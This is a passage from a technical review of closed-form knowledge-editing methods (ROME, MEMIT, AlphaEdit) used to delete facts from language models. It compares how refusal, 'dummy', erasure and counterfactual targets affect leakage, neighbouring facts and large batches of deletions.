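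The same paper says that deletion should ideally approximate retraining from scratch without the data. The two aims are compatible only if the retrained model would refuse to answer. If it would guess, an edit that writes a refusal makes the edited model less like the retrained one.

TOFU takes as its standard a model retrained without the deleted data. Such retraining is exact deletion by definition, and it gives researchers something definite to compare with, whereas people can disagree about what makes a good refusal. A guess from the retrained model may be false, but it reveals nothing learned from the deleted text.

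TOFU's retrained reference model is likely to guess when a question names an author it hasn't seen. It was fine-tuned on confident answers about invented authors, which would do little to teach it to refuse. The tests of GROM showed that its replies share much of the expected wording, whereas "I don't know" would share very little. A fabricated answer therefore scores higher than a refusal when answers are judged by how closely their wording matches the reference model's.

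Forget Quality is more complicated because it depends on the Truth Ratio (the probability of the wrong answers relative to that of the right one) rather than on the reply itself. Suppose there are five wrong answers and the probabilities are already corrected for length.

| Model | Right answer | Wrong answers, average | Truth Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Retrained, guesses | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
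| Refuses, but still favours the right answer | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |
| Refuses, with no preference left | 0.005 | 0.005 | 1 |
| States one of the five wrong answers | 0.005 | 0.18 | 36 |

A refusal doesn't in itself change the ratio. If the model still gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones, Forget Quality can show that its ignorance is false. If that difference is gone, Forget Quality can't distinguish the refusing model from the retrained one. But refusal training doesn't aim to remove the difference, so a model that guesses evenly among the answers may well score better than one that refuses.

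A strong counterfactual can also fail by making one wrong answer far too likely. This matters because Hossain and Kagal took their incorrect targets from the wrong answers supplied with TOFU, which are probably the ones the Truth Ratio uses.

Maximum entropy implies another standard. Yu and colleagues describe it as matching the predictions of a randomly initialised model. Such a model hasn't been trained on the deleted data or on any English, so "f o o" is reasonably close to its output. Few users would want that reply, though it doesn't state a falsehood.

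Patil and colleagues start from what a developer could release, so they reject wrong answers because a false address or phone number could send people to a stranger. The same objection applies to erasure, yet they test erasure as a serious defence.

Much of the disagreement comes from using one standard to judge both whether the fact is gone and what users should read. The best way to judge whether the fact is gone is to measure which answers the edited model still prefers and compare it with a retrained model. What users should read is a separate choice, and for a chat model a refusal is easier to defend than a guess. Researchers could test both at once by training TOFU's reference model to refuse questions about authors it has never seen. To match it, an edited model would have to stop preferring the old answer and also say that it doesn't know.

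## How does the replacement affect neighbouring facts?

An edit aimed at one fact also changes the matrix's output for other keys. The replacement target determines the size and direction of that change, and the keys determine how much of it reaches each neighbouring fact. In GPT-J, facts that share the deleted answer are damaged least when the edit writes "I don't know" or "dummy", and most when it writes a counterfactual or uses erasure. Other facts about the same subject are at greater risk, but this damage was measured with edits that wrote specific new answers, not refusals or dummy words.

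### How much of the edit reaches another key

The formula that explained why reworded questions escape a ROME edit also gives the effect on a different fact. For that fact's key k', the edited matrix returns

W'k' = Wk' + a(k')(v* − Wk*), where a(k') = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk' / (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*

The edit adds the residual v* − Wk*, scaled by the overlap a(k'), to the layer's output for the neighbour. The residual depends on the target, but the overlap depends only on C and the two keys, so it is the same whether the edit writes "Paris" or "dummy".

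In the Space Needle example, k* is (1, 0) and C is the identity. Suppose the Smith Tower, another Seattle landmark, has the key (0.6, 0.8), so the overlap is 0.6. If the other layers again contribute (1, 0.5), the edits have these effects on the Smith Tower.

| Value written for the Space Needle | Residual | Value for the Smith Tower | Probability of "Seattle" for the Smith Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
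| No edit | – | (1.2, 0.8) | 71% |
| (0, 0) | (−2, 0) | (0, 0.8) | 43% |
| (−0.5, 0) | (−2.5, 0) | (−0.3, 0.8) | 35% |
| (0, 3) | (−2, 3) | (0, 2.6) | 11% |

All three edits remove the Smith Tower's push towards "Seattle", but writing "Paris" also adds a push of 1.8 towards "Paris". That addition would not harm the model's recall of a landmark that is in Paris.

For one fact in one layer, MEMIT applies only s/(1 + s) of the residual and scales the neighbour's shift by the same fraction, so it weakens both the deletion and the spill-over. AlphaEdit keeps the shift close to zero for keys on its protected list, whatever the target.

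Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived the same term and measured the overlap between 128 CounterFact facts in GPT-J and in models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families. Most overlaps were close to zero, and closer in larger models, but a few were very large. In the first layer of four models, "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky" had an overlap above 0.95. In GPT-J, the overlap was 1.00 both for that pair and for "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1".

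Hu and colleagues take these pairs as evidence that the model stores related knowledge together. A simpler explanation is that both names in each pair probably end in the same token. GPT-J's first MLP works in parallel with the first attention block, so it has no information about earlier tokens. Two names with the same last token therefore get identical keys there. ROME edits a later layer, where the keys also reflect the rest of the name.

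Large overlaps can also link a subject to text that isn't about it. *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) reports that the key for Michael Jordan closely resembles one from a passage related to Kobe. *SUIT* (2025) measured how edits changed hidden states on unedited CounterFact facts and found the largest shifts generally at the last token of the subject's name, where these methods take their keys.

### Other facts about the same subject

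Questions about the same subject can have an overlap close to 1, because the key at "Needle" is the same whether the words after it are about the city, the architect or the opening year. Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, compared the keys that MEMIT uses in GPT-J for two facts about one subject and found a cosine similarity close to 1. Words placed before the subject can reduce the overlap. In *Keys to Robust Edits*, rewording a prompt or shuffling its words usually lowered a related measure of key similarity from 1 to less than 0.4.

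The edited layer therefore returns roughly v* for every question that starts with the name. Whether the model then outputs "dummy" depends on how later layers combine v* with the rest of the question.

ROME's penalty on drift in the subject's meaning, K(z), pushes the search towards a vector that produces the replacement only after certain words. A vector that produced "dummy" after any words would also produce it after "The Space Needle is a", where the unedited model might predict "tower", and the penalty would be high. The search therefore favours a vector that leads to "dummy" after "is located in the city of" but not after "is a".

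However, the objective contains only those two prompts, so nothing in it protects the architect or the opening year, and the penalty covers only the next word after "is a". Even with the weight of 100 that Meng and colleagues give it, the penalty doesn't always preserve what kind of thing the subject is. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL generated text in which Microsoft had used *Sonic Drift 2* for years as a standard for Microsoft Office, while GPT-J's text still described it as a game.

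Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Relation Also Knows*, measured the damage by adding unrelated facts about the same subject to CounterFact. An answer counts as preserved if it is still more probable than the word the edit wrote. If an edit makes Lionel Messi a native speaker of Chinese, for example, the model should still give "FC Barcelona" a higher probability than "Chinese" as the name of his club. The table gives the share of answers preserved and, for comparison, the score on CounterFact's usual neighbourhood prompts, which are about other subjects.

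| Model | Same subject, before | Same subject, after ROME | Other subjects, before | Other subjects, after ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 100 | 41.1 | 78.6 | 76.0 |
| GPT-J | 100 | 48.5 | 83.7 | 79.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 100 | 53.6 | 81.2 | 77.4 |

The same-subject scores start at 100% because Liu and colleagues built the test from the models' own top predictions. Even so, the losses are much larger than on the usual neighbourhood prompts, which barely detect this side effect. In about half the cases or more, the written word scored higher than the right answer to a question it had nothing to do with.

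*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) calls the same failure an over-ripple error. After an edit that changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syrian, a model may answer "Syria" when asked about his language.

The meaning of a written answer can also change what the model generates about related facts. In the Messi example, GPT-2 XL generated Shanghai Shenhua as his club after the edit, although the edit had written only "Chinese". After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text crediting him with inventing the first vaccine. A counterfactual can therefore lead the model to produce falsehoods about the subject that were not part of the edit and that read like ordinary facts.

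"Dummy" has no such associations, so its spread would probably be easier to notice. The same odd word would turn up in answers about the architect or the opening year. A refusal could spread if the search finds a vector that makes the Space Needle look like an unfamiliar name, since the model might then refuse every question about it. Both predictions are based on the formula and on tests with other targets. Liu and colleagues' test could check them with only a new target string, but nobody seems to have run it that way.

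A model can also refuse to answer when no edit has inserted a refusal. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced RippleEdits, a set of 4,000 edits with questions about related facts. Its scores cover only edits that worked and questions that the model answered correctly beforehand. When asked about other facts on the same subject that should not have changed, GPT-2 XL still gave the right answer 37.6% of the time after ROME and 39.1% after MEMIT.

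The study also sorted 200 failed answers per model after ROME edits. These include failures on questions whose answers should have changed.

| Model | Original answer unchanged | Abstained, e.g. "unknown" | Wrong answer or unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| GPT-NeoX | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| LLaMA | 20.5% | 45% | 34.5% |

All these edits wrote a specific answer, yet between a third and almost half of the failures were abstentions. The model may therefore still abstain on neighbouring facts even when the replacement is a specific answer.

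The shared key also causes trouble when two facts about one person are deleted. Duan and colleagues found that ROME and MEMIT edits interfere with earlier edits to the same subject. If MEMIT edits both facts in one calculation, with identical keys and a large s, the layer returns roughly the midpoint of the two new values, so two different wrong answers would each be only half written. Using "dummy" as the target for both facts may work better, because the midpoint of two values that both lead to "dummy" is more likely to lead there too. Duan and colleagues did not test this, since their edits wrote a different answer for each fact.

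One remedy is to add prompts about the architect and the opening year to the penalty in the search for v*, though each step would then need more computation. *Neighboring Perturbations of Knowledge Editing on Large Language Models* (2024) tried a related idea for edits that add a further answer to a question. Its method limits how much an edit changes the probabilities of other answers, and it reduced the damage to neighbouring knowledge but did not prevent it.

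Liu and colleagues instead moved the edit to the last token of the prompt, where the key reflects the relation as well as the subject. In GPT-J this preserved 83.3% of the same-subject facts, but the score on other subjects fell to 65.5, or to 23.7 without an extra constraint to protect them. Success on rephrased questions also fell, from 99.0% with ROME to 74.2%. Moving the edit therefore shifts much of the damage from facts about the same subject to facts about other subjects.

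### Facts with the same answer

Patil and colleagues are the main source on how the target affects other subjects. They measured how much accuracy fell on CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, which share the deleted fact's relation and answer. The table gives the drop in percentage points.

| Target | GPT-J, ROME | GPT-J, MEMIT | GPT-2 XL, ROME | GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | Llama-2-7B, ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
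| Counterfactual | 9.6 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 15.5 |
| Erasure | 8.7 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 16.2 |
| Head Projection | 6.4 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 16.8 |
| Maximum entropy | 6.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 17.1 |
| "dummy" | 3.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 15.2 |
| "I don't know" | 3.2 | – | – | – | – |

These losses are large relative to GPT-J's accuracy before any edit, which was only 34% on CounterFact questions with one-token answers. If its accuracy on the neighbourhood prompts was similar, a loss of 9.6 points means that deleting a single fact reduced that accuracy by more than a quarter. The damage was also local, since no ROME target in the table lowered GPT-J's accuracy on random facts by more than one point.

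"Dummy" has the smallest loss in every setting where "I don't know" was not tested, and erasure's loss is more than twice as large in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. In GPT-J, the loss with "I don't know" was only 0.6 points smaller than with "dummy", and its edits were a little weaker.

Erasure damages neighbouring facts in this test because it lowers the score of "Seattle", which is the correct answer for every neighbour. Writing a counterfactual such as "Paris" does similar damage. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so raising the score of "Paris" also lowers the probability of "Seattle".

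A rough calculation suggests why "dummy" does less harm. Suppose the deleted question and its neighbour start with the same probabilities: 70% for the right answer, 10% for the wrong answer that a counterfactual would write, and one in a million for "dummy". On the deleted question, writing either the counterfactual or "dummy" raises that answer to 95%, and erasure cuts the old answer to 0.2%. If log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), change in proportion to the overlap, the neighbour's right answer ends up with these probabilities.

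| Overlap | Erasure | Counterfactual | "dummy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 51% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 3% | 23% | 68% |
| 0.9 | 0.4% | 6% | 15% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 4% | 4% |

"Dummy" is initially so unlikely that a partial edit can't make it the model's top answer, whereas a much smaller change is enough for another city. This advantage disappears at an overlap of 1, so the low figures for "dummy" on other subjects are weak evidence about facts that share the edited fact's subject. The calculation is only a rough sketch. For instance, it predicts that erasure does clearly more damage than a counterfactual, but in GPT-J the counterfactual did slightly more.

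ZeroUnlearn disrupts this group more, because it removes the old answer's direction from the layer's output for every key, even where the overlap is zero.

### Facts with the same relation but another answer

Subjects of the same type, such as two landmarks or two physicists, tend to have partly similar keys. Meng and colleagues chose CounterFact's neighbours partly because they expected the model to represent them similarly to the edited subject. But those neighbours also share the edited subject's original answer, so the test can't separate the effect of similar keys from the effect of a shared answer.

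The formula suggests that the targets would rank differently for a landmark in Rome. Erasing "Seattle" lowers the score of a word to which the model already gave little probability for that landmark, so erasure should do less harm than its 8.7 points suggest. A counterfactual such as "Paris" is still a plausible alternative to "Rome", so the harm it does should remain. "Dummy" should again have little effect when the overlap is partial. A designer who cares about facts with other answers would need a new test set to confirm this.

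The effect can be small in individual examples. After the edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL still generated text describing Robert Millikan as working in astronomy.

### Do gentler targets damage less because they delete less?

For reworded questions in GPT-J with ROME, the evidence fits this suspicion exactly. The six targets, ordered from least leakage to most, are counterfactual, erasure, Head Projection, maximum entropy, "dummy" and "I don't know". This is also their order from most damage to neighbouring facts to least.

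A reworded question and a neighbouring fact both have keys that partly resemble k*, and the formula handles them alike, so the replacement's effects on them might go together. A target that takes effect at partial overlap hides the deleted answer when someone rewords the question, but it also displaces the right answer for other landmarks. If the target needs almost full overlap, the other landmarks keep their right answers, but a reworded question still brings out the deleted one.

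The trade-off does not always hold. The clearest exception is GPT-2 XL with ROME, where "dummy" leaked less than erasure on both internal-state tests and no more on reworded questions (5.6% against 6.1%), yet did half as much damage to neighbouring facts. The "dummy" edits also had the higher Rewrite Score, so the smaller damage was not simply the result of weaker edits.

Internal-state leakage in GPT-J doesn't follow the pattern either. The counterfactual left the old answer fully recoverable from the model's internal states and did the most damage to neighbouring facts. Maximum entropy removed almost every trace of the answer and did less damage than erasure. With MEMIT, maximum entropy leaked most on reworded questions, yet did as much damage as erasure.

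Adding paraphrases to the erasure objective was also a poor trade-off. In GPT-J with ROME, it lowered scores on neighbouring facts by 6.2 points, compared with 3.8 for "dummy", and leaked about as much on reworded questions. When Patil and colleagues made these edits more aggressive to reduce the leakage, the loss rose to 27.8 points on neighbouring facts and 4.7 on random facts.

The suspicion is most convincing for "dummy" with MEMIT in GPT-J, where a weaker edit probably explains part of why the loss was only 1.0 point. The Rewrite Score was well below erasure's, and leakage was higher on all three tests.

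Fine-tuning results give some reason to think that the choice of target affects neighbouring facts independently of the closed-form formula. When Patil and colleagues trained the same matrix step by step under a constraint, scores on neighbouring facts fell by 27.0 points with erasure and 5.6 with "dummy", although both edits nearly reached their objectives. But the deleted fact leaked about twice as much on reworded questions with "dummy" as with erasure.

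In Llama-2, the choice of target hardly mattered, with losses between about 15 and 17 points for every target in the table. The counterfactual's 15.5 is one of the figures that may be copying errors, but the losses for the other targets are also similar. Patil and colleagues had to change several of ROME's settings for this model, including the limit on how far v* may move from the old value. If most searches for v* reached that limit, their residuals would have had similar lengths and so done similar damage. The low Rewrite Scores of "dummy" and the counterfactual fit this explanation, but the paper doesn't report how often the searches reached the limit.

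### Facts that imply the deleted one

Some neighbouring facts have to change because they reveal the deleted answer, although such changes have so far counted as damage. If an edit deletes the name of a child's father, but the model can still name the child's mother and her husband, someone can often work out the father from those two facts.

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls a deletion superficial if it removes the target fact but leaves others from which the target follows. After a deep deletion, the target no longer follows from the remaining facts. A minimal deep deletion also keeps as many other facts as possible. In the example, it is enough to delete either the fact that identifies the child's mother or the fact that identifies the mother's husband.

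More recent work treats deletion as a separate problem from ordinary editing. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) points out that editing methods usually trace a change forward to its consequences, whereas deletion has to trace the target back to the facts that support it and choose which of those to remove. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tests deletion with six forms of inference, including modus ponens, which derives q from p and "if p, then q".

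Spill-over can accidentally help make a superficial edit deep. If the edit deletes who a child's father is, the model may still be able to infer it from who the mother is and who her husband is. The facts about the child's mother and father have the same subject, the child, so they share a key, and a "dummy" or a refusal that spreads to the question about the mother also breaks the inference. The fact about the mother's husband has a different subject and will probably remain intact. A counterfactual might break the same link by making the model name the wrong mother, but the model would then be making a second false statement about a family.

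A designer can't count on an edit to change the other facts that logically follow from it. RippleEdits includes questions that test this, such as who a person's siblings are after a change of mother. GPT-2 XL gave the answer implied by the edit in only 26.5% of cases after ROME and 29.0% after MEMIT. Writing a false father therefore doesn't reliably make the model's other facts about the family consistent with him. Writing "dummy" or a refusal avoids this problem because neither names a new father, but both also leave in place the facts from which the real one could be inferred.

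Deliberately removing those premises takes further edits, each of which can affect its own neighbouring facts. Even the reverse of an edited fact needs a separate edit. Meng and colleagues note that ROME's edits work in one direction, so changing the Space Needle's location does not change the model's answer when someone asks for Seattle's iconic landmark. The second edit would use a key for "Seattle", and writing a refusal there could make the model refuse all other questions about the city.

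## What changes when hundreds or thousands of facts are deleted together?

Writing one replacement, such as "dummy" or a refusal, into a model hundreds of times is easier than writing hundreds of different sentences, but a shared replacement may spread to unlisted subjects. The formula for joint edits predicts this when the listed subjects have a lot in common. Tests on invented authors and contracts fit the prediction, although they did not count how often the replacement appeared for unlisted subjects.

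MEMIT can solve for all the deletions in one calculation, whereas ROME edits one fact at a time, so deleting 400 facts with ROME means changing the same matrix 400 times in succession.

### One value for every key

MEMIT's update for a batch is Δ = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V* − WK and V* holds the new values. *Enhancing Data Privacy in Large Language Models through Private Association Editing* (Venditti, Ruzzetti and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula to replace private data.

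Suppose the n forgotten keys k₁, …, kₙ all get the same new value v. Then V*Kᵀ = v(k₁ + … + kₙ)ᵀ, and

RKᵀ = v(Σkᵢ)ᵀ − WKKᵀ

The target appears only in the first term, where it multiplies the sum of the keys. A feature that all n subjects share is added to that sum n times, while a feature of only one subject is added once. If the keys belong to 400 novelists, the sum mostly encodes what novelists have in common, so the update can also push the output for a novelist who isn't on the list towards v.

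As an example, let C₀ be the identity matrix and give every novelist's key two parts at right angles. One part is the same for all novelists and has a squared length of 0.1. The other is unique to the novelist, at right angles to everyone else's, and has a squared length of 0.9. With this C₀, the update can also be written as R(I + KᵀK)⁻¹Kᵀ. The entries of KᵀK are 1 on the diagonal and 0.1 elsewhere, and the key k' of an unlisted novelist has a dot product of 0.1 with every listed key. Multiplying out gives

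Δk' = g r̄, where g = 0.1n/(1.9 + 0.1n)

and r̄ is the average of the n residuals. The unlisted novelist's value therefore moves by a fraction g of the average change that the edit demands for the listed ones.

The table shows how strongly the update writes the new value, where 1 means the value is written in full. When the targets differ, the table gives the length of the combined push, assuming the targets are equally long and at right angles to one another.

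| Facts deleted | Listed novelist, shared target | Unlisted novelist, shared target | Unlisted novelist, different targets | Unlisted novelist, shared target, C₀ 100 times larger in the shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.34 |

With 1,000 deletions and a shared target, the layer responds in almost the same way to novelists on the deletion list and novelists who aren't on it. If each deletion has a different target, the targets largely cancel, because the average of their vectors is much shorter than any one of them. Real answers would cancel less, since the vectors for two cities or two book titles probably share features.

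C₀ limits the spread wherever the shared part of the keys is common in ordinary text. In the last column, the same spread takes 100 times as many deletions. MEMIT typically gives C₀ a weight of 15,000, which makes ordinary text count for about as much as 15,000 forgotten keys. Ten deletions therefore have little effect, but several thousand have a substantial one. This protection is weakest when the forgotten subjects share something that ordinary text rarely contains, such as the format of one company's customer records.

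AlphaEdit removes the protected directions from each key before using it. If the part the keys share lies entirely in those directions, the target doesn't spread through it, however many facts are deleted. If some of the shared part remains, the target can spread through it more freely, because AlphaEdit's formula has no C₀ term to limit it.

The targets could also rank differently in a large batch than they do for single facts, because they affect the average residual r̄ differently. Replacing every city with another city may leave the average value nearly unchanged, which makes r̄ small. Using "dummy" for every fact keeps r̄ large. Counterfactuals did the most damage to neighbouring facts in GPT-J when Patil and colleagues deleted one fact at a time, but in a batch of thousands they might damage unlisted subjects less than "dummy" does.

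All this is inferred from the formula. ROME and MEMIT search for v separately for each fact, so v is not exactly the same for every subject, even when the target string is. *K-Edit* (2025), which builds on MEMIT, describes MEMIT as computing the desired changes independently before applying them together. But the spread depends on the average residual, so the separate values need only share a component, and values that all lead to "dummy" presumably do.

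### Do refusals reach unlisted subjects?

The PISTOL results in *Editing as Unlearning* come close to a test of this. Using AlphaEdit to write refusals for 20 contract questions damaged Llama-2's answers to the other contract questions. After 40 refusals, the overlap between those answers and the correct ones was 0.01. The model still scored 0.73 on world facts, down from about 0.82 before any deletion, so the damage was mostly confined to contracts.

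When AlphaEdit deleted world facts instead, the other world facts survived, and their overlap stayed between 0.67 and 0.75 as the number of deletions rose from 20 to 80. This is what we would expect if the target spreads to other facts through what their keys share, because questions about contracts resemble one another far more than questions about authors, capitals and universities do.

But the contract facts also came from fine-tuning, which may have made them more fragile. DPO training, which doesn't use the formula, had the same effect in Llama-2, with scores of 0.01 on the other contracts and 0.73 on world facts. In Mistral, 40 AlphaEdit refusals reduced both scores to 0.02, so the whole model failed. The scores measure word overlap, which doesn't distinguish refusals from nonsense, so they don't show that the refusals themselves spread.

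### Four hundred deletions with three targets

Hossain and Kagal used ROME on Llama-2-7B to edit all 400 questions in TOFU's 10% task, and compared "dummy", an incorrect answer and an avoidant answer as replacements. In every row except Forget Quality, a higher score means more of what the row measures.

| Measure | Retrained model | "dummy" | Incorrect answer | Avoidant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
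| New target, edited questions | – | 0.985 | 0.046 | 0.090 |
| New target, reworded questions | – | 0.975 | 0.046 | 0.094 |
| Overlap with correct answer, deleted authors | 0.408 | 0.041 | 0.099 | 0.036 |
| Overlap, retained authors | 0.976 | 0.089 | 0.090 | 0.030 |
| Overlap, real authors | 0.923 | 0.126 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| Overlap, world facts | 0.897 | 0.626 | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| Model Utility | 0.614 | 0.153 | – | – |
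| Forget Quality | 1 | 0.121 | – | – |

ROME successfully wrote only one target, "dummy". When asked about an author's genre, the edited model kept repeating that word. With incorrect answers as targets, a sample reply consisted mostly of "the" and "elements". With avoidant answers, the reply mixed stray letters with "I have" and "authors", which look like fragments of the intended answers. Hossain and Kagal tried other learning rates and limits on the size of the change, but could not restore reasonable output.

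They attribute the collapse to the repeated edits and the greater complexity of the targets. TOFU's structure may be another reason. Its 400 questions are about only 20 authors, so if the edits used the author's name as the subject, ROME had to write 20 different sentences for each author under nearly the same key. Each edit would partly overwrite the last. With "dummy" as the target, all 20 edits write the same word, and after a few of them the model may already answer the next question with "dummy". ROME's search would then stop almost at once and add very little.

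The pattern of damage after the "dummy" edits fits the argument about shared keys, even though ROME doesn't use the batch formula. Overlap fell by about 90% for the retained invented authors and 86% for real authors, but by only 30% for world facts. The model learned about the real authors in pretraining, so the fragility of fine-tuned facts can't explain the damage to those facts. "Dummy" probably spread from the 20 listed authors to authors in general, but the tests measured the loss of correct answers, not what replaced them.

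"Dummy" passed the forgetting test with a Forget Quality of 0.121, but this is weak evidence of a good deletion because the test covers only the deleted questions. Even on those questions, the edited model differed from the retrained model on other measures. It reproduced 4% of the expected wording, compared with 41% for the retrained model, and gave the correct answers an average probability score of 0.012, compared with 0.148.

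The edited model also lost much of its preference for correct answers about the authors it was meant to retain. On those authors, the rescaled Truth Ratio, which is higher when the model favours the right answer, fell to 0.228, against 0.471 for the retrained model. General damage to the model's knowledge of authors could therefore have helped it pass the test. Such damage doesn't guarantee a pass, because gradient ascent reduced Model Utility to zero and still clearly failed.

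The low Model Utility is due in large part to the scores on the retained authors. Without those three scores, the harmonic mean would be 0.32 after the "dummy" edits and 0.57 for the retrained model. That is still a large loss, but much smaller than the fall from 0.614 to 0.153 with them included.

Hossain and Kagal also tested two methods that aren't closed-form weight edits, WISE and IKE (which adds examples to the prompt). With IKE, the incorrect answers passed the forgetting test, at 0.249, and "dummy" failed, so the advantage of "dummy" with ROME doesn't hold for every way of changing a model's answers.

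### Merging questions into fewer edits

Using the same refusal for several facts lets an editor combine them into fewer edits. *Editing as Unlearning* joined several of 80 questions about world facts into one prompt and gave it a single refusal. The table shows how much Llama-2's answers overlapped with the correct ones after the edits. The overlap should be low for deleted answers and high for retained ones.

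| Questions per edit | Number of edits | ROME: deleted | ROME: retained | MEMIT: deleted | MEMIT: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.83 |

Merging two questions at a time doesn't help. With five, both editors keep most of the answers meant to be retained and still remove nearly all the answers meant to be deleted. With ten, most of the deleted answers come back, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of retaining a longer context.

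The paper combines the two measures into one score, the retained overlap plus one minus the deleted overlap. At five questions per edit, the detailed results give 1.622 for ROME and 1.646 for MEMIT. The main text gives 1.632 for MEMIT, which matches the row for four questions. AlphaEdit scored 1.636 without merging. Merging therefore brought ROME and MEMIT, which otherwise broke the model, to about the same score as AlphaEdit.

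When MEMIT deleted 20 facts with 20 separate edits, the retained overlap was 0.21, but with 20 merged edits covering 80 facts it was 0.71. Having fewer edits therefore can't be the whole reason that merging keeps the overlap higher. Perhaps an edit made for a long merged prompt has less effect on a short question asked alone.

That would raise a doubt about the deletions too, because the paper doesn't specify whether the test asked the 80 deleted questions separately or in merged form. Spill-over from a few edited subjects probably didn't remove the answers to separate questions, since it should also have damaged the answers to the retained questions. If the test used the merged prompts, some answers might return when a user asks for one fact at a time. Anyone relying on merging should check this first.

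### Placeholders for private data

Hundreds of deletions with a repeated target don't always ruin a model. In *Private Memorization Editing*, Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025) edited GPT-J to remove email addresses, phone numbers and URLs it had memorised from its training text. Before the edits, the model output 866 of these items when prompted with the 200 tokens that came before each one. The edits replaced each item with a placeholder for its type, such as "mail@domain.com" for every email address.

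The PME method uses the same least-squares formula as MEMIT, but it takes its key at the last token of the original training passage instead of at the person's name. It edits every layer in proportion to an estimate of how much that layer contributed to the old output, and it searches for a separate value for each prompt.

Ruzzetti and colleagues tried to extract the data again with prompts of 50, 100 and 200 tokens. Before the edits, these prompts had produced 2,179 leaks in total. (The paper's summary gives 2,655, which seems to count one group of 476 email addresses twice.) After the edits, the paper reports 5 leaks with PME and 20 with MEMIT. Prompts that named the person without quoting the training text produced 114 leaks before the edits, none after PME and three after MEMIT.

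Neither method changed GPT-J's general ability much. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10.88 to 10.89 with PME and to 10.93 with MEMIT, and its accuracy on three standard tests changed by at most one percentage point. The extraction test checked only one continuation of each prompt, so it was less demanding than the 20-guess tests of Patil and colleagues.

The edits caused the model to produce some items that it had not produced before. At each prompt length, it produced between 376 and 422 new addresses, numbers or URLs after MEMIT, and between 54 and 74 after PME. Before the edits, it had produced more than 8,000 in each case. At most four of the new items at any length were correct. These totals don't show how many of the new items were copies of the placeholder, given out for people who weren't on the list.

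Several differences from the TOFU experiment could explain why GPT-J kept working after its edits. Long passages of training text may have less in common with one another than questions about authors do. A placeholder in the form of an email address is also close to what the model was about to write, which should keep the average residual small. And the edits were applied jointly, which ROME can't do.

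The method used to apply the edits seems to matter a great deal. When Venditti and colleagues replaced email addresses in GPT-J with masked ones, the model's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage stayed at about 60% after MEMIT but fell to zero after R-ROME, a variant of ROME.

### A thousand facts at once

Lin and colleagues tested the largest list in these experiments, 1,000 facts from CounterFact. Their test of ZeroUnlearn used the gradient-descent version. The table also includes results for the closed-form version, from a separate test on Llama-3.2-3B. The scores again look like percentages of prompts answered correctly.

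| Edit | Llama-3.2: old answer | Llama-3.2: rephrased | Llama-3.2: neighbours | Llama-3.1: old answer | Llama-3.1: neighbours | Qwen-3: old answer | Qwen-3: neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1 | 19.6 | 20.6 | 27.7 | 23.4 | 14.9 | 13.3 |
| ROME | 21.9 | 19.6 | 20.5 | 27.3 | 23.2 | 14.6 | 13.4 |
| MEMIT | 13.8 | 14.5 | 17.8 | 5.3 | 19.5 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 1.4 | 10.2 | 15.7 | 0.5 | 15.5 | 0.4 | 11.0 |
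| ZeroUnlearn, gradient descent | 0.0 | 5.1 | 12.4 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 0.4 | 9.5 |
| ZeroUnlearn, closed form | 6.7 | 8.5 | 12.2 | – | – | – | – |

On that reading, Llama-3.2 answered correctly on 221 of the 1,000 facts before editing. MEMIT left 138 of those answers in place, AlphaEdit left 14 and the gradient version left none. But the gradient version removed two fifths of the model's correct answers on neighbourhood prompts, while AlphaEdit removed about a quarter. In Qwen-3, the gradient version deleted no more facts than AlphaEdit and did more damage.

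We can learn little about replacement targets from this comparison, because Lin and colleagues don't state which target they gave ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. If those editors wrote a different false answer for each fact while ZeroUnlearn wrote one neutral state for all the facts, the differences in results could come from the target as well as the method.

ROME's row shows almost no deletion and no damage, which is hard to believe if 1,000 edits had accumulated. In the TOFU experiment, 400 ROME edits wrecked Llama-2, and 80 did so in *Editing as Unlearning*. The test may not have kept all the edits in the same model.

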